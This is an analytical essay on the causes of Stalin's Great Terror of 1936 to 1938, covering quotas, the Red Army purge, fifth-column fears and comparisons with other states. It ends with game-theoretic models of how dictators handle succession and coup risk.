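The Terror began with opponents Stalin had already defeated. In August 1936, at the first of three show trials in Moscow, Grigory Zinoviev and other former party leaders confessed to terrorist plots, and the state executed them. Khlevniuk (2015) writes in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* that Stalin himself worked out the charge that his old opponents had become terrorists and foreign agents. In September, Stalin made Nikolai Yezhov head of the NKVD, the ministry that ran the secret police.

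Stalin then turned on the officials who governed the country for him. At a Central Committee meeting in February and March 1937, he described a conspiracy linking hostile foreign powers with opponents at home. Fifty-eight first secretaries then ran the party in the republics and regions. Twenty-four had lost their posts by the start of July, 11 more lost theirs that month, and almost all the rest were gone by the end of the year. The police usually arrested and shot them, then arrested the people around them.

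In May 1937 the police arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence commissar, who confessed under torture to being a German agent. On 11 June a closed court condemned him and seven other commanders for leading a "military-fascist plot", and all eight were executed by the end of the next day.

Most of the killing was still to come. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* reports that Stalin sent a top-secret telegram on 3 July giving 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot" and to set up troikas, three-man panels that could sentence people quickly. Yezhov signed the detailed instructions, NKVD Order No. 00447, on 30 July. The order, published in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions*, targeted former kulaks, church activists, former oppositionists and criminals, among others. The police had to sort them into a first category, to be shot, and a second, to serve long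 terms in camps or prisons. Each region received quotas for both.

Orton (2023) notes in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* that the operation began in August and was supposed to take four months but lasted fifteen. The national operations against minorities ran at the same time.

Ducoulombier points out that the Terror ended in November 1938 as it had begun, with a secret order that Stalin and his closest colleagues drew up. Stalin dismissed Yezhov that month and later had him shot.

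### Who were the dead?

The official count is 681,692 executions. *Great Purge* on Kris Yotam's wiki gives that figure and 116,000 deaths in the camps, and reports estimates from 700,000 to 1.2 million. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Khlevniuk cites a later check of police statistics that found 740,000 death sentences between October 1936 and November 1938, about 8.5 per cent above the official number. Michael Ellman's estimate of 950,000 to 1.2 million includes people who died in detention. Werth, in *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, counts 690,000 death sentences in the sixteen months from August 1937, or about 1,400 a day.

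Few of the dead were people who could have replaced Stalin. Order No. 00447 accounts for 387,000 of the executions and the operations against minorities for roughly 247,000, together about 93 per cent of the official total. The remaining 48,000 or so include all those from the show trials and the purges of the party, the army and the ministries. An explanation that covers only Stalin's possible rivals would therefore leave out most of the killing.

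### Who set the quotas?

To set the first quotas, Moscow reviewed and corrected regional police reports of how many suspects they had in their files. The NKVD's central office wrote the quotas into the order, and the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved it on 31 July 1937. Any increase needed Moscow's consent.

Moscow gave that consent often. The original quotas were 75,950 people for shooting and about 193,000 for the camps, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*. By the end, twice as many people had been sent to the camps and five times as many had been shot as the original quotas allowed. Regional police and party chiefs kept asking for more. As late as 31 January 1938, the Politburo told most troikas to finish by 15 February but let those in listed regions carry on, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *31 january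 1938 pb 5748* (2017).

The American historian J. Arch Getty gives regional officials a much larger part in starting the killing. He describes a leadership that felt weak and was under pressure from powerful officials. In Khlevniuk's summary of his account, Stalin wanted to use the new 1936 constitution to hold elections with more than one candidate, which would have let voters remove regional secretaries who had grown too strong. The constitution also gave the vote back to former kulaks. The secretaries were afraid of losing, so they made Stalin drop the contested elections and pressed him into approving mass arrests of their likely opponents.

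Khlevniuk rejects almost every step of this argument. He says nobody has found evidence that Stalin meant to allow a real contest, or that the secretaries could dictate anything to him. In March 1937, Stalin criticized Anton Vainov, the party secretary in Yaroslavl, fairly mildly. By May Vainov had lost practically all his duties, and in June the police arrested him and shot him soon afterwards. By the time Order No. 00447 appeared, more than half of the 58 first secretaries had lost their posts, and the rest had every reason to do what they thought Stalin wanted.

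Western Siberia is the best case for Getty's argument. On 28 June 1937, before Stalin's telegram to the regions, the Politburo approved a request from its party secretary, Robert Eikhe, to execute the leaders of a supposed rebel organisation of exiled kulaks. But the idea seems to have come from Moscow. On 2 June, Yezhov's deputy had told the regional police chief, Sergei Mironov, to look into an underground network there, adding that Yezhov considered the matter very important. Mironov sent back fabricated evidence, which Yezhov passed to Stalin before Eikhe made his request.

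Other historians have looked for pressure from ordinary people, who sent the authorities many denunciations, but these seem to have started few cases. In the Tomsk police archive, researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the files they studied. Late in 1937 Yezhov asked regional offices to report conspiracies that workers or farmers had helped to expose, and the Omsk office replied that there were none. The police already had lists of suspects, and torture gave them more names than they needed.

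Propaganda may have mattered more than denunciations. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* presents a working paper by Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and Hans-Joachim Voth covering 1920 to 1940. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength was associated with roughly 40 per cent more arrests. Moscow's broadcasts could have had this effect by stirring up the public or by showing local officials what was expected of them.

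Khlevniuk's account of who made the decisions is more convincing. Regional officials raised the death toll, but they did so through requests that Stalin could have refused. This doesn't settle whether Stalin felt secure, because a ruler can have complete control of his government and still fear it. Getty could therefore be right that the leadership felt weak, even if the regional secretaries had no power over Stalin.

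Nikolai Bukharin, the best-known defendant at the last show trial, seems to have thought that Stalin had more than one motive. He wrote to Stalin from prison that the general purge was connected with both the approach of war and a "transition to democracy". Khlevniuk complains that Getty quoted only the part about democracy.

### What happened to the generals?

The purge of the Red Army offers the best evidence on how Stalin's victims differed from those he spared. For *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin (2025) collected biographies of everyone at the top of the armed forces, from brigade commanders to marshals, including men of equivalent rank such as naval officers, military lawyers and doctors. The abstract gives a total of 1,863, but the text of the latest full version (January 2025) gives 1,864. The paper analyses the 1,844 who were still alive in May 1937.

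Firing squads killed at least 780 of these officers, or about 42 per cent. Another 28 died while awaiting trial, often from torture or suicide, and two killed themselves during arrest. Up to 161 went to labour camps, where at least 68 of them died. The police arrested 117 more but later released them, and at least 95 of those returned to service and fought in the war. In all, the police arrested about 59 per cent of the high command. Most trials of senior officers lasted 10 to 15 minutes, without a defence lawyer, and always ended in conviction.

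The risk to officers rose steeply with rank. Among officers whose fate is known, the purge killed or imprisoned 50 per cent of brigade commanders, 62 per cent of division commanders and 87 per cent of those above them. Army doctors, who had no troops to lead, were safer than regular officers of the same rank. Both patterns are what we would expect if Stalin was worried about a coup.

Nationality and foreign contacts also affected an officer's risk. With other characteristics held at their averages, a Latvian officer had a 90 per cent chance of death or imprisonment, compared with 53 per cent for a Russian. Jews, Ukrainians and Belarusians were also at greater risk than Russians. Officers who had visited Germany on official business while the two armies were cooperating were about 13 percentage points more likely to be killed or imprisoned than similar officers who had not. Veterans of the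 First Cavalry Army were about 12 points less likely. Stalin's defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had come from that civil war force, and although he supported the purge, he sometimes protected people he knew.

The most surprising result is that younger officers were at greater risk. A 40-year-old officer had a 66 per cent chance of death or imprisonment, while an otherwise average 60-year-old had a 38 per cent chance. Zakharov and Sonin take this as a sign that Stalin targeted competent officers. If two men held the same rank, the younger one had reached it sooner, so he was probably more able. That would fit Egorov and Sonin's argument that insecure rulers prefer mediocre subordinates.

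The other measures of competence give this interpretation only mixed support. Officers who had reached the rank of major or higher in the tsar's army were at greater risk in one version of the analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zakharov and Sonin accounted for officers' past connections. Early winners of the Order of the Red Banner, then the only Soviet military award, were at no greater risk than other officers. Youth might also have worried Stalin for a different reason. Zakharov and Sonin note that younger men are more inclined to take risks, and a coup is extremely risky.

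Zakharov and Sonin also looked at 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941. About a third were promoted during the war, and younger generals were more likely to be promoted, even after allowing for rank and type of post. So Stalin had removed the kind of officer the army later promoted. This is some evidence that the purge contributed to the disasters of 1941, although armies at war may also prefer younger generals for their stamina.

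Even if the purge weakened the army, it could have made sense for Stalin personally. A successful coup would probably have killed him, while a weaker army mainly endangered soldiers and civilians, unless Germany won outright. Harrison counts Stalin's mistakes in anticipating the German attack among his worst, and thinks he made them because he feared a foreign enemy too little, whereas excessive fear of enemies at home led to the disaster of collectivisation.

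Together, the characteristics in Zakharov and Sonin's data explain less than a fifth of the variation in who suffered. Some of the rest was presumably due to chance, such as whose name someone happened to think of under torture.

### Was Stalin reacting to a plot?

A ruler who has found a real plot should choose his victims differently from one who is only taking precautions. Suppose twelve generals form a ring in which each trusts only the two beside him, and a coup needs three adjacent generals acting together. If the ruler can arrest four of them but has no particular suspect, he should take every third man, because that leaves only isolated pairs. If he learns that one general is plotting, he should arrest that man and those nearest to him, whom he has probably recruited.

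Zakharov and Sonin use a more general version of this reasoning to test whether Stalin was reacting to a known conspiracy. From service records they identified 6,749 pairs of officers and their immediate superiors. If the police had been following a plot from one man to the next, both members of a pair should often have suffered the same fate. But the correlation between their fates never rose above 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect match. Men who had served under Tukhachevsky or the others tried with him had a slightly higher risk of arrest in the spring of 1937, but there was no clear difference after that.

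An officer was about 28 per cent more likely to be arrested on any given day if a present or former commander had been arrested, but being Latvian roughly doubled the risk. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive, meaning that Stalin punished officers to make a future coup less likely, not because of anything they had done or because a coup was imminent.

Peter Whitewood, a historian who published several studies of the purge in 2015, thinks Stalin was reacting to a threat that didn't exist. In his view, Soviet leaders sincerely feared a foreign-backed coup, and Stalin wrongly came to believe that spies had penetrated the army. Whitewood thinks this belief led to the wider Terror, because Stalin approved the mass operations only after he was convinced of a large military conspiracy. The dates fit, since Stalin's telegram to the regions went out three weeks after Tukhachevsky's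 execution.

The evidence from the pairs is less of a problem for Whitewood than it first appears, because it counts against a plot that spread down the chain of command. Spies would not need to recruit their subordinates, so a ruler looking for spies might start with officers who had been to Germany or had a foreign background. Those officers were at greater risk. However, a ruler who was only taking precautions might use the same signs, so we can't tell from the choice of victims whether Stalin was looking for spies or only taking precautions.

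The timing of the Latvian arrests fits a precaution better than a spy hunt. Latvian officers were no more likely than Russian officers to be arrested until the last quarter of 1937. Their risk then rose sharply, around the time Yezhov ordered a nationwide operation against Latvians. The police were apparently applying a new policy to a whole nationality rather than gradually discovering that particular Latvian generals were spies.

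Stalin's own instructions don't settle whether he believed in a conspiracy. In one letter he asked the police to question several people to get evidence against army officers who had once belonged to an opposition party. In another he ordered the torture of a prisoner, probably a former deputy head of the secret police, to learn about "agents of Poland". He might have given these orders to uncover a conspiracy he believed in, or to justify arrests he had already decided on. But he had also written of foreign agents during an investigation in 1934, well before this purge, which makes it harder to dismiss the later talk of spies as a pretext. Many of the relevant police files are still closed.

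### Fear or opportunity?

The army could have overthrown Stalin even if none of its officers was planning to, so his insecurity was real and came from his position. But that danger had existed for years, and he had dealt with it much less violently. In 1931 the police arrested about 3,000 people in a purge aimed at officers from the old imperial army. In the Ukrainian military district, which suffered most, they arrested 305 officers and executed 27. Stalin was much the same man in 1937 and held the same office, so something else must have changed, such as his information, his power or the danger from abroad.

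Stalin's power had certainly grown. Sudduth's research on other dictatorships suggests that rulers purge when their elites are too weak to respond, and in 1937 the Soviet elite hardly responded. The arrests of generals stretched over many months, so the survivors had plenty of warning, but none attempted a coup.

The order of the arrests also suggests that Stalin and Yezhov were managing the risk of a coup. Division commanders were at particular risk in the spring of 1937, when the purge began. Military lawyers, who could in theory have objected to the arrests, were fairly safe until the second half of 1938. The army's political officers were at first in no more danger than regular officers, but they too were targeted more often towards the end. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that Stalin needed the cooperation of the lawyers and political officers early on but not later. The order of the arrests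 shows that Stalin acted deliberately, but he may still have been afraid.

Opportunity is a much weaker explanation for the mass operations. Killing a marshal removed a possible successor and freed a post for someone more loyal. Shooting a former kulak who worked on a building site did neither, and the state lost his labour. The killing was also secret, which limited its use as a warning to others. A ruler who felt completely safe would have gained little from 387,000 such shootings, so they are probably better evidence of fear than the generals' deaths are.

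Khlevniuk thinks several motives worked together. Historians who share his view of Stalin's control have pointed to the elections, to plans for remaking society and to a supposed fifth column of people inside the country who might help a foreign enemy. Khlevniuk argues that Stalin saw enemies at home as more dangerous in 1937 because the international situation was getting worse. Others look to Stalin's psychology. Matthew Lenoe stresses Stalin's fear after a gunman killed the Leningrad party leader, Sergei Kirov, in December 1934. But repression had eased at several points in 1934 and 1935 despite the murder, so fear of assassination can't explain the timing by itself.

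Danger alone also doesn't easily explain why the Terror ended in November 1938. By then Germany had taken Austria and part of Czechoslovakia, and war looked closer than it had when the mass shootings began. Stalin may have believed that he had destroyed most of his enemies, or he may have seen that the arrests were damaging the state.

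## When do war scares lead to mass repression of whole groups?

At the Central Committee meeting of early 1937, Stalin said that winning a battle takes several corps of soldiers, but a few spies at headquarters are enough to undo the victory. A ruler who thinks like this and expects a war has a reason to attack people who have done nothing, because of what they might do. This is called preventive repression. In a war scare, its target is usually a supposed fifth column of people ready to help a foreign enemy.

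Suppose a ruler thinks that 50 of the 1,000 people in a minority near the border would help an invader, but he doesn't know which 50. If war comes, each of the 50 will do him 100 units of damage. He loses 1 unit for each person he removes, which is the value of the lost worker, because he gives no weight to the person's life. He loses 0.2 units for each person he investigates properly.

If he puts the chance of war at 10 per cent, the expected damage is 500. Removing everyone would cost 1,000, so he investigates everyone and removes only the 50 who would help an invader, which costs 250. If the chance of war rises to 30 per cent, the expected damage is 1,500, and removing everyone becomes better than doing nothing, though investigating everyone is still much better if there is time. But if the police can investigate only 200 people before the war starts, his best choice is to investigate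 that many and remove the other 800 solely because they belong to the minority, although about 760 of them would never have helped an invader.

The result depends on numbers the ruler has to guess. If only 5 of the 1,000 would help an invader, removing everyone would not be worthwhile for the ruler even if war were certain.

Harrison adds in *The Dictator and Defense* that repression works faster than rearmament. A strong army protects better against a foreign enemy, but it takes years to build, while a ruler can order arrests at once. A ruler surprised by a new foreign threat therefore represses more than he would if he had had time to arm. Harrison finds this pattern in some years of the 1930s. It might help explain why the Terror could end in November 1938, when war was closer than before, because rearmament had had time to catch up, although Stalin was also having his commanders shot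 during part of that time.

### When does a ruler wait?

Some rulers who expect trouble don't try to prevent it. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) compares preventive repression with reactive repression, which begins only after opponents have mobilised. In its model, the ruler chooses how dangerous to make political activity of any kind, and citizens then support him, oppose him or stay at home. The drawback of prevention is that it also keeps his supporters at home, because they already have what they want and see little reason to take risks for it.

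Suppose a supporter would lose 10 if the ruler fell, and he and others like him could prevent it by turning out. Under police restrictions, he would lose 2 by turning out. If he thinks the ruler has a 10 per cent chance of falling, he expects to lose only 1 by staying at home, so he stays. If the ruler lifts the restrictions and the opposition fills the streets, the chance might rise to 50 per cent and the loss from turning out might drop to 1. The supporter now expects to lose 5 by staying at home, so he comes out to defend the regime.

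A ruler who can deter almost everyone will repress in advance, but one who can deter only the less committed opponents may do better to stop repressing, let opponents show themselves, and bet that his frightened supporters will save him. Slantchev and Matush use this bet to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe let protests grow in 1989 even though their security forces still obeyed orders. Because the ruler's choice can flip at a threshold, a modest loss of police capacity can suddenly end preventive repression.

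The model covers only opponents at home, but war would probably make the bet worse, since many of the ruler's soldiers would be at the front and a foreign army could help his opponents. If so, mass preventive repression is most likely when a ruler fears a war and has police strong enough to act first, as Stalin did in 1937. But relying on such police can also endanger him. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models the agencies that do this work and concludes that opportunities for corruption distort their incentives and make the ruler less likely to survive.

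### The war scare of 1927

Soviet leaders had good reason to connect war with revolution, because a wartime revolution had brought them to power. Defeat by Japan had helped cause the uprising of 1905, and defeats by Germany had helped cause the revolutions of 1917.

In May 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, and there was much talk of war in Moscow. No country was planning to attack, and according to Harrison the Soviet leadership knew that its neighbours had no immediate plans to. It had more reason to worry about opinion at home. Mikhail Kalinin, the formal head of state, had told the Politburo in January that many peasants would not defend Soviet power enthusiastically. In August the secret police reported that workers were saying that if war came they would kill the managers first, or use their weapons to make a second revolution. In 1932 the police claimed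 that kulaks near Moscow were telling people to put up with the collective farms for a while, because Japan would soon attack and free them.

These reports are poor evidence of an organised fifth column, because the police were listening for disloyalty and most people who talk about killing a manager never do it. But many peasants were angry, especially after the state took their land and grain, and a leader had some reason to think that some of them would welcome an invader.

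The 1927 scare did not lead to killing on the scale of 1937. The danger was mostly imaginary, and the state still had a weak hold on the countryside. Ten years later Japan had taken Manchuria, Germany was rearming under Hitler, and the two countries had signed a pact against international communism.

James Harris, who wrote *The Great Fear*, argues in The Conversation that bad intelligence had prepared Soviet leaders to overreact. For much of the 1920s and 1930s, they expected an invasion by coalitions of capitalist states, but no such coalitions existed. They also set production targets that nobody could meet, then mistook the resulting breakdowns and protests for the work of counter-revolutionaries. By the time Germany and Japan became a real threat, Soviet leaders already believed the country was full of enemies.

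### The lesson from Spain

These fears got a name during the Spanish Civil War. In October 1936, as four columns of General Franco's troops approached Madrid, his fellow general Emilio Mola claimed to have a "fifth column" inside the city. The Soviet Union was backing the Republican government against Franco, and Stalin blamed the Republicans' defeats on traitors. After the fall of Málaga in February 1937, he had Soviet representatives in Spain press for a purge of "Franco agents and saboteurs" from army headquarters. A few days later he wanted the politically unreliable "old specialists" removed as well.

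Stalin thought about the Soviet Union in the same way. He wrote on a draft of a speech by Molotov, beside a passage about people who had abandoned the party, that it would be worse if they did so in wartime. On 2 June he told his military council that the arrested generals "wanted to turn the USSR into another Spain". Geoffrey Roberts writes in *Stalin Spain and the Making of a Warlord* (2023) that events in Spain fed the Terror, while Soviet campaigns against "Trotskyists" reached the Spanish left.

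Khlevniuk argues in *Stalin* that the mass operations were meant to destroy a potential fifth column before a war began, and the historian Hiroaki Kuromiya has made a similar argument. This motive would explain why the targets included former kulaks, priests, tsarist officials, veterans of the White armies and members of banned parties, who had little in common except a reason to side with an invader.

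The police's instructions are also consistent with a ruler who thought there was no time to sort the guilty from the innocent. *The Great Terror*, a chapter in a biography of Yezhov, describes a conference of regional police chiefs in July 1937. One of the chiefs later testified that Yezhov had told them to "beat, destroy without sorting out" and had called some innocent deaths inevitable. Another, Sergei Mironov, testified that Yezhov had dismissed his doubts about weak evidence and told him to act more boldly. Both men were under arrest when they testified in 1939, after Yezhov's fall, and had strong reason to blame him, but other sources report that he said much the same.

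Fear of invasion explains less well why the Terror also targeted ordinary criminals. In April 1937 Yezhov wrote to Stalin that camps and prisons were releasing more than 60,000 people a month, that the police found jobs for no more than 7,000 of them, and that many of the others went back to crime. He proposed keeping prisoners who had not reformed in the camps for up to three more years. Three months later Stalin ordered the police to shoot the most hostile of the criminals who had returned home. According to a review of his book, *Nicolas Werth, L’ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs* (2008), Werth thinks the Terror was above all a huge project of social engineering, meant to rid the country of "socially harmful" and "ethnically suspect" people. Stalin could have wanted both to prepare for invasion and to reshape society, and the preparations for war may have been a convenient time to remove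 people the police had long wanted to get rid of.

Sergey Bondarenko, a historian at the human rights society Memorial, also combines the two in Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). He says the foreign situation played an enormous role, but that terror had by then become the government's main way of carrying out any social change. He also stresses that the police arrested street cleaners, housewives and athletes, and that nobody was safe. A hunt for likely collaborators does not easily explain such unpredictable arrests, though names extracted under torture would account for some of them.

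### Poles, Germans and Koreans

The national operations are the clearest case of using group membership as evidence. The police targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns, Greeks, Iranians and others whom the leadership thought foreign powers could easily recruit. They also arrested Soviet railway workers who had come home from Harbin, in Japanese-controlled Manchuria.

In the Polish operation, the largest, the police sentenced 139,835 people between August 1937 and November 1938 and shot 111,091 of them, nearly 80 per cent. In the operation against kulaks and other "anti-Soviet elements", they shot about half of those sentenced. IPN's *The Polish Operation* reports the historian Terry Martin's calculation that Poles were about 31 times more likely to be shot than members of other Soviet ethnic groups. Werth reports another 46,367 executions in the operations against Greeks, Romanians, Finns,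 Estonians, Iranians, Afghans and others. Stalin followed the operations closely. He urged Yezhov to keep "cleaning out this Polish spy filth", and in January 1938 he asked what the police had done to arrest "all Iranians in Baku and Azerbaijan".

Japan invaded China in July 1937, and on 21 August the Soviet leadership ordered the removal of all Koreans from the border regions of the Soviet Far East, to keep out Japanese spies. The police deported more than 170,000 people that autumn. Many Koreans hated Japan, which had annexed their country in 1910, but the order covered them too.

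Deportation was enough to keep possible collaborators away from an invading army. A Korean family in Central Asia could not have guided Japanese troops to a Siberian bridge, and a Pole in a distant labour camp could not have helped Poland. Fear of a fifth column therefore explains Stalin's choice of these groups much better than it explains why he had so many of their members shot. The shootings may partly reflect experience with the deported kulaks, many of whom had escaped or gone home by 1937.

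During the war Stalin deported the Chechens, Ingush, Crimean Tatars and Meskhetian Turks, and *The Disturbing Return of the Fifth Column* (Mylonas and Radnitz, 2022) quotes his police chief accusing deportees of having "crossed over to the side of the fascist occupiers". This accusation contradicts Molotov's claim, decades later, that because of the Terror the country had no fifth column during the war. Either the accusation was true and the Terror had not prevented a fifth column, or it was false and the government was still punishing whole peoples for imaginary treason.

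### The Sino-Soviet border

China and the Soviet Union were allies until relations broke down in 1959, and each had people of the other's main ethnic group living near the border. China pressed Soviet citizens in the border region of Xinjiang to leave, and by the end of 1959 more than 88 per cent of those registered there had gone. It also expelled ethnic Russians with dual nationality and sent Han Chinese, the country's majority group, to settle the frontier, many of them on paramilitary farms.

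Population records suggest that the quarrel caused much of this movement. A comparison of the four provinces on the Soviet border with the rest of China, before and after 1959, shows an estimated increase of at least 300,000 extra people in the border provinces. Migration there dropped again after relations improved in 1982, which suggests that China had not simply been filling empty land. Inside Xinjiang, the Han share of the population grew about twice as much along the low-lying northern border, which was easy to cross, as in the region as a whole.

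The Sino-Soviet split cut the Russian population of Xinjiang's counties by nearly half on average, but it had no such effect on Kazakhs or Uyghurs, who also had relatives on the Soviet side. When about 75,000 of them fled across the border in 1962, China sealed it to keep the rest in. Russians ran the Soviet Union, so they looked like possible agents in a way that Kazakhs apparently didn't. On the Soviet side, the Chinese population of four border regions fell by about a third, but the censuses were too far apart to show that the split caused the decline.

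Neither government shot these minorities in large numbers, even though both were communist dictatorships that feared subversion from across the border. The groups were small and had somewhere to go, which made them easy to expel. Fear of foreign agents can therefore lead a government to expel a group without massacring it.

### When do accusations spread?

In *Enemies Within* (2022), Harris Mylonas and Scott Radnitz draw on case studies from three continents to examine how governments and other groups use fifth-column claims and how the accused respond. In an article published the same year, they write that war, threats to a country's territory and meddling by rival states make such claims more common. The type of rivalry influences who comes under suspicion. Suspicion fell mainly on ethnic minorities when Europe's empires were breaking up, and on supposed ideological sympathisers during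 the Cold War.

But leaders also make these claims without a war. In Turkey, the government blamed the attempted coup of July 2016 on the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, its former ally. *When Fifth Columns Fall* (Fabbe and Balıkçıoğlu 2022) finds that the government's accusations extended guilt to people who were merely close to the movement, and led other political Islamists to signal their loyalty. A ruler can value such signals even when no foreign power threatens him.

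Accusations can also be self-fulfilling. Mylonas and Radnitz point out that a persecuted group may turn to a foreign government for protection, which looks like proof of the original charge.

### Armenians and Japanese Americans

The Armenian genocide and the American internment of people of Japanese descent both followed wartime suspicion of a minority. In 1915, when the Ottoman Empire was at war with Russia and some Armenians were fighting on the Russian side, its rulers deported Armenians from across Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Massacres, hunger and disease killed around a million people. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States interned more than 100,000 Japanese Americans, almost all of whom survived. Mylonas and Radnitz note that it did so even though intelligence reports had found no credible evidence of large-scale espionage or sabotage.

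Institutions probably account for part of this difference. A small group of party leaders controlled the Ottoman government, and no court or parliament could stop them. American courts did not prevent internment either, and in December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. But on the same day it ruled that the government could not keep detaining citizens whom it conceded were loyal. An American official who had ordered mass shootings would have had to answer to Congress and the press as well as the courts.

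The Ottomans, however, were fighting an invasion on their own soil, while the American mainland was fairly safe, so we can't tell from these two cases how much institutions mattered. The American case does show that elected leaders can also treat ancestry as evidence of disloyalty.

Hawaii is a useful comparison because it had the same government as California but was in more danger, since Japan had bombed it. More than a third of its people were of Japanese descent, yet the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them, partly because the islands' economy could not run without the group. In the example of the border minority, this would be a case where removing each person does too much damage.

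### Did leaders believe in the threat or use it?

A ruler who invents a threat to justify repression would probably talk about it differently in private. Harris says historians expected Stalin's papers, opened in 2000, to show this difference, but they did not find it. For years, his letters to colleagues had described failing officials as possible enemies. In 1932 he called the designers of a canal "bunglers (or covert enemies)". In October 1937 he told prize-winning miners and metalworkers at a Kremlin reception that even they might be working for foreign intelligence, and officials then cut the remark from the record. Instructions and private letters can be performances too, but it is hard to see what he gained from insulting his guests in a remark that was then hidden.

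Secrecy also helps show whether a leader believes there are traitors or is using the idea of them to rally the public. Rallying people against traitors requires talking about them, as Vladimir Putin did in March 2022 when he warned Russians of a Western-backed fifth column. Soviet newspapers were full of spies in 1937, which helped mobilise people, but the government kept the mass shootings secret, so the shootings could not have been meant to rally the public.

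Stalin helped to invent evidence. He contributed almost a page to a *Pravda* article about how foreign intelligence recruited Soviet citizens, including a story of an official in Japan trapped by meetings with an "aristocratic lady". Khlevniuk thinks the article's examples were mostly fictitious. Harrison thinks Stalin was inventing examples of a threat he believed in. Stalin probably believed in a fifth column in general and knew, or did not care, that many of the particular spies were made up.

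The scare of 1927 looks more like one that Soviet leaders used deliberately. They knew no attack was imminent, and Harrison says Moscow sometimes exaggerated such alarms for dramatic effect. That November, the party expelled Leon Trotsky, Stalin's main rival, after Stalin's side had spent months accusing the opposition of dividing the country in the face of war. Even then, the police reports about peasants and workers gave the leaders something real to fear.

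## Does an unsettled succession make ageing rulers more dangerous?

Even a ruler with no rivals or fear of invasion will die, and the people around him have to plan for it. The succession crisis in a dictatorship "casts a long shadow before", as the political scientist Myron Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*. If the ruler names no heir, his supporters can't count on keeping their positions after his death, so they have less reason to be loyal as he ages. If he names one, he reassures them but creates a rival who gains from his death. John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock suggested solving it by leaving power to a son, who is usually young enough to wait.

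### Who gains by waiting?

Suppose a ruler has ten years to live and his heir is a son of 35 who expects to reach 75. If the son waits, he will rule for 30 years. A successful coup now would give him 40 years, but it has only a 60 per cent chance of success and he dies if it fails. A coup therefore gives him an expected 24 years, so he waits. If the heir is instead a brother of 60 who also expects to reach 75, waiting gives him five years and a coup gives him an expected nine, so he attempts one.

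The son should wait only if he trusts his father. If he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that his father will kill him first, waiting is worth less than 24 years and he too should strike. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, argues that this mutual fear can cause conflict even when the heir isn't greedy, and can drive him to rebel before he is strong enough. Heirs have had good reason to be afraid. Zhou identified 27 Chinese crown princes since 221 BC who lost their title, and 21 of them were executed, either by the monarch who took it away or by the next one.

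Courtiers make a similar calculation. Suppose a minister hopes for 20 more years in office and would get all of them by joining a successful coup. If the coup has the same 60 per cent chance of success, he can expect 12 years from joining it. If the ruler has named no heir, the minister has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of keeping his post after the ruler dies. He can then expect about 15 years from staying loyal if the ruler has 12 years left, but only about nine if the ruler has two years left, in which case he joins the plot. Even with two years left, an heir with, say, a 90 per cent chance of keeping him on would raise the expected return from loyalty to about 18 years.

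An ageing ruler without a safe heir can get the same result by force. If he purges or divides his ministers until a coup has a 40 per cent chance of success, joining one is worth eight years to them, so they wait for him to die. He could therefore become crueller as he ages without any change in his temperament.

Zhou's model counts against the idea that rulers become most dangerous at the very end of their lives. In the model, conflict between a ruler and his heir is most likely in the middle of their relationship, when the heir has built up power and the ruler is still healthy. A ruler close to death has little time in power left to protect, so he gains more from a smooth handover than from removing his heir, provided that he cares what happens afterwards.

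### The ruler's own record

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *The Killing Game* (2015) considers what a ruler does with a rival he has just defeated. If he spares the rival, the rival may try again. Executing him gives the ruler a quieter reign, but whoever eventually overthrows the ruler will know about the execution and may be too frightened to let him live.

Suppose that holding on to power is worth 10 to a ruler, a safe retirement 4 and death 0. He has a 30 per cent chance of losing power if he spares a rival and a 20 per cent chance if he executes him. If the next ruler would show the same mercy, sparing the rival is worth 8.2 and executing him is worth 8, so the ruler spares him. Because a ruler who has already executed several rivals can expect no mercy whatever he does, sparing this one is worth only 7 to him and executing him is still worth 8, so he executes him.

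If this is right, a ruler's record does more than his age to make him dangerous, and a long reign gives him time to acquire a bad one. The model also implies that rulers in a dynasty have a stronger incentive to kill the person they replace, presumably because a deposed king or his children keep a claim to the throne.

The Ottoman Empire had no formal succession rule for about two centuries. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, describes how a sultan's sons governed provinces and raced to the capital when he died. The one who won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others were murdered. Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled when he took the throne in 1595, and a gentler prince would have faced the same danger from them.

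In the seventeenth century the Ottoman dynasty moved towards passing the throne to the eldest male and confined the other princes to the palace. Sultans killed their brothers less often after that, but were no safer themselves, because mutinous soldiers now had a replacement close at hand. Mutineers deposed and killed Osman II in 1622 and Ibrahim in 1648.

### Do succession rules protect rulers?

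*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, with agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's eldest brother inherits, and election, in which nobles usually chose someone from the royal family.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
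|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

They compared different periods in the same state, controlling for parliaments, religion and foreign threats. They found that, compared with election, primogeniture cut a monarch's risk of being deposed by about 66 per cent, while seniority made it about 2.6 times as high. An heir close to the ruler's own age therefore seems to be worse for him than no clear heir.

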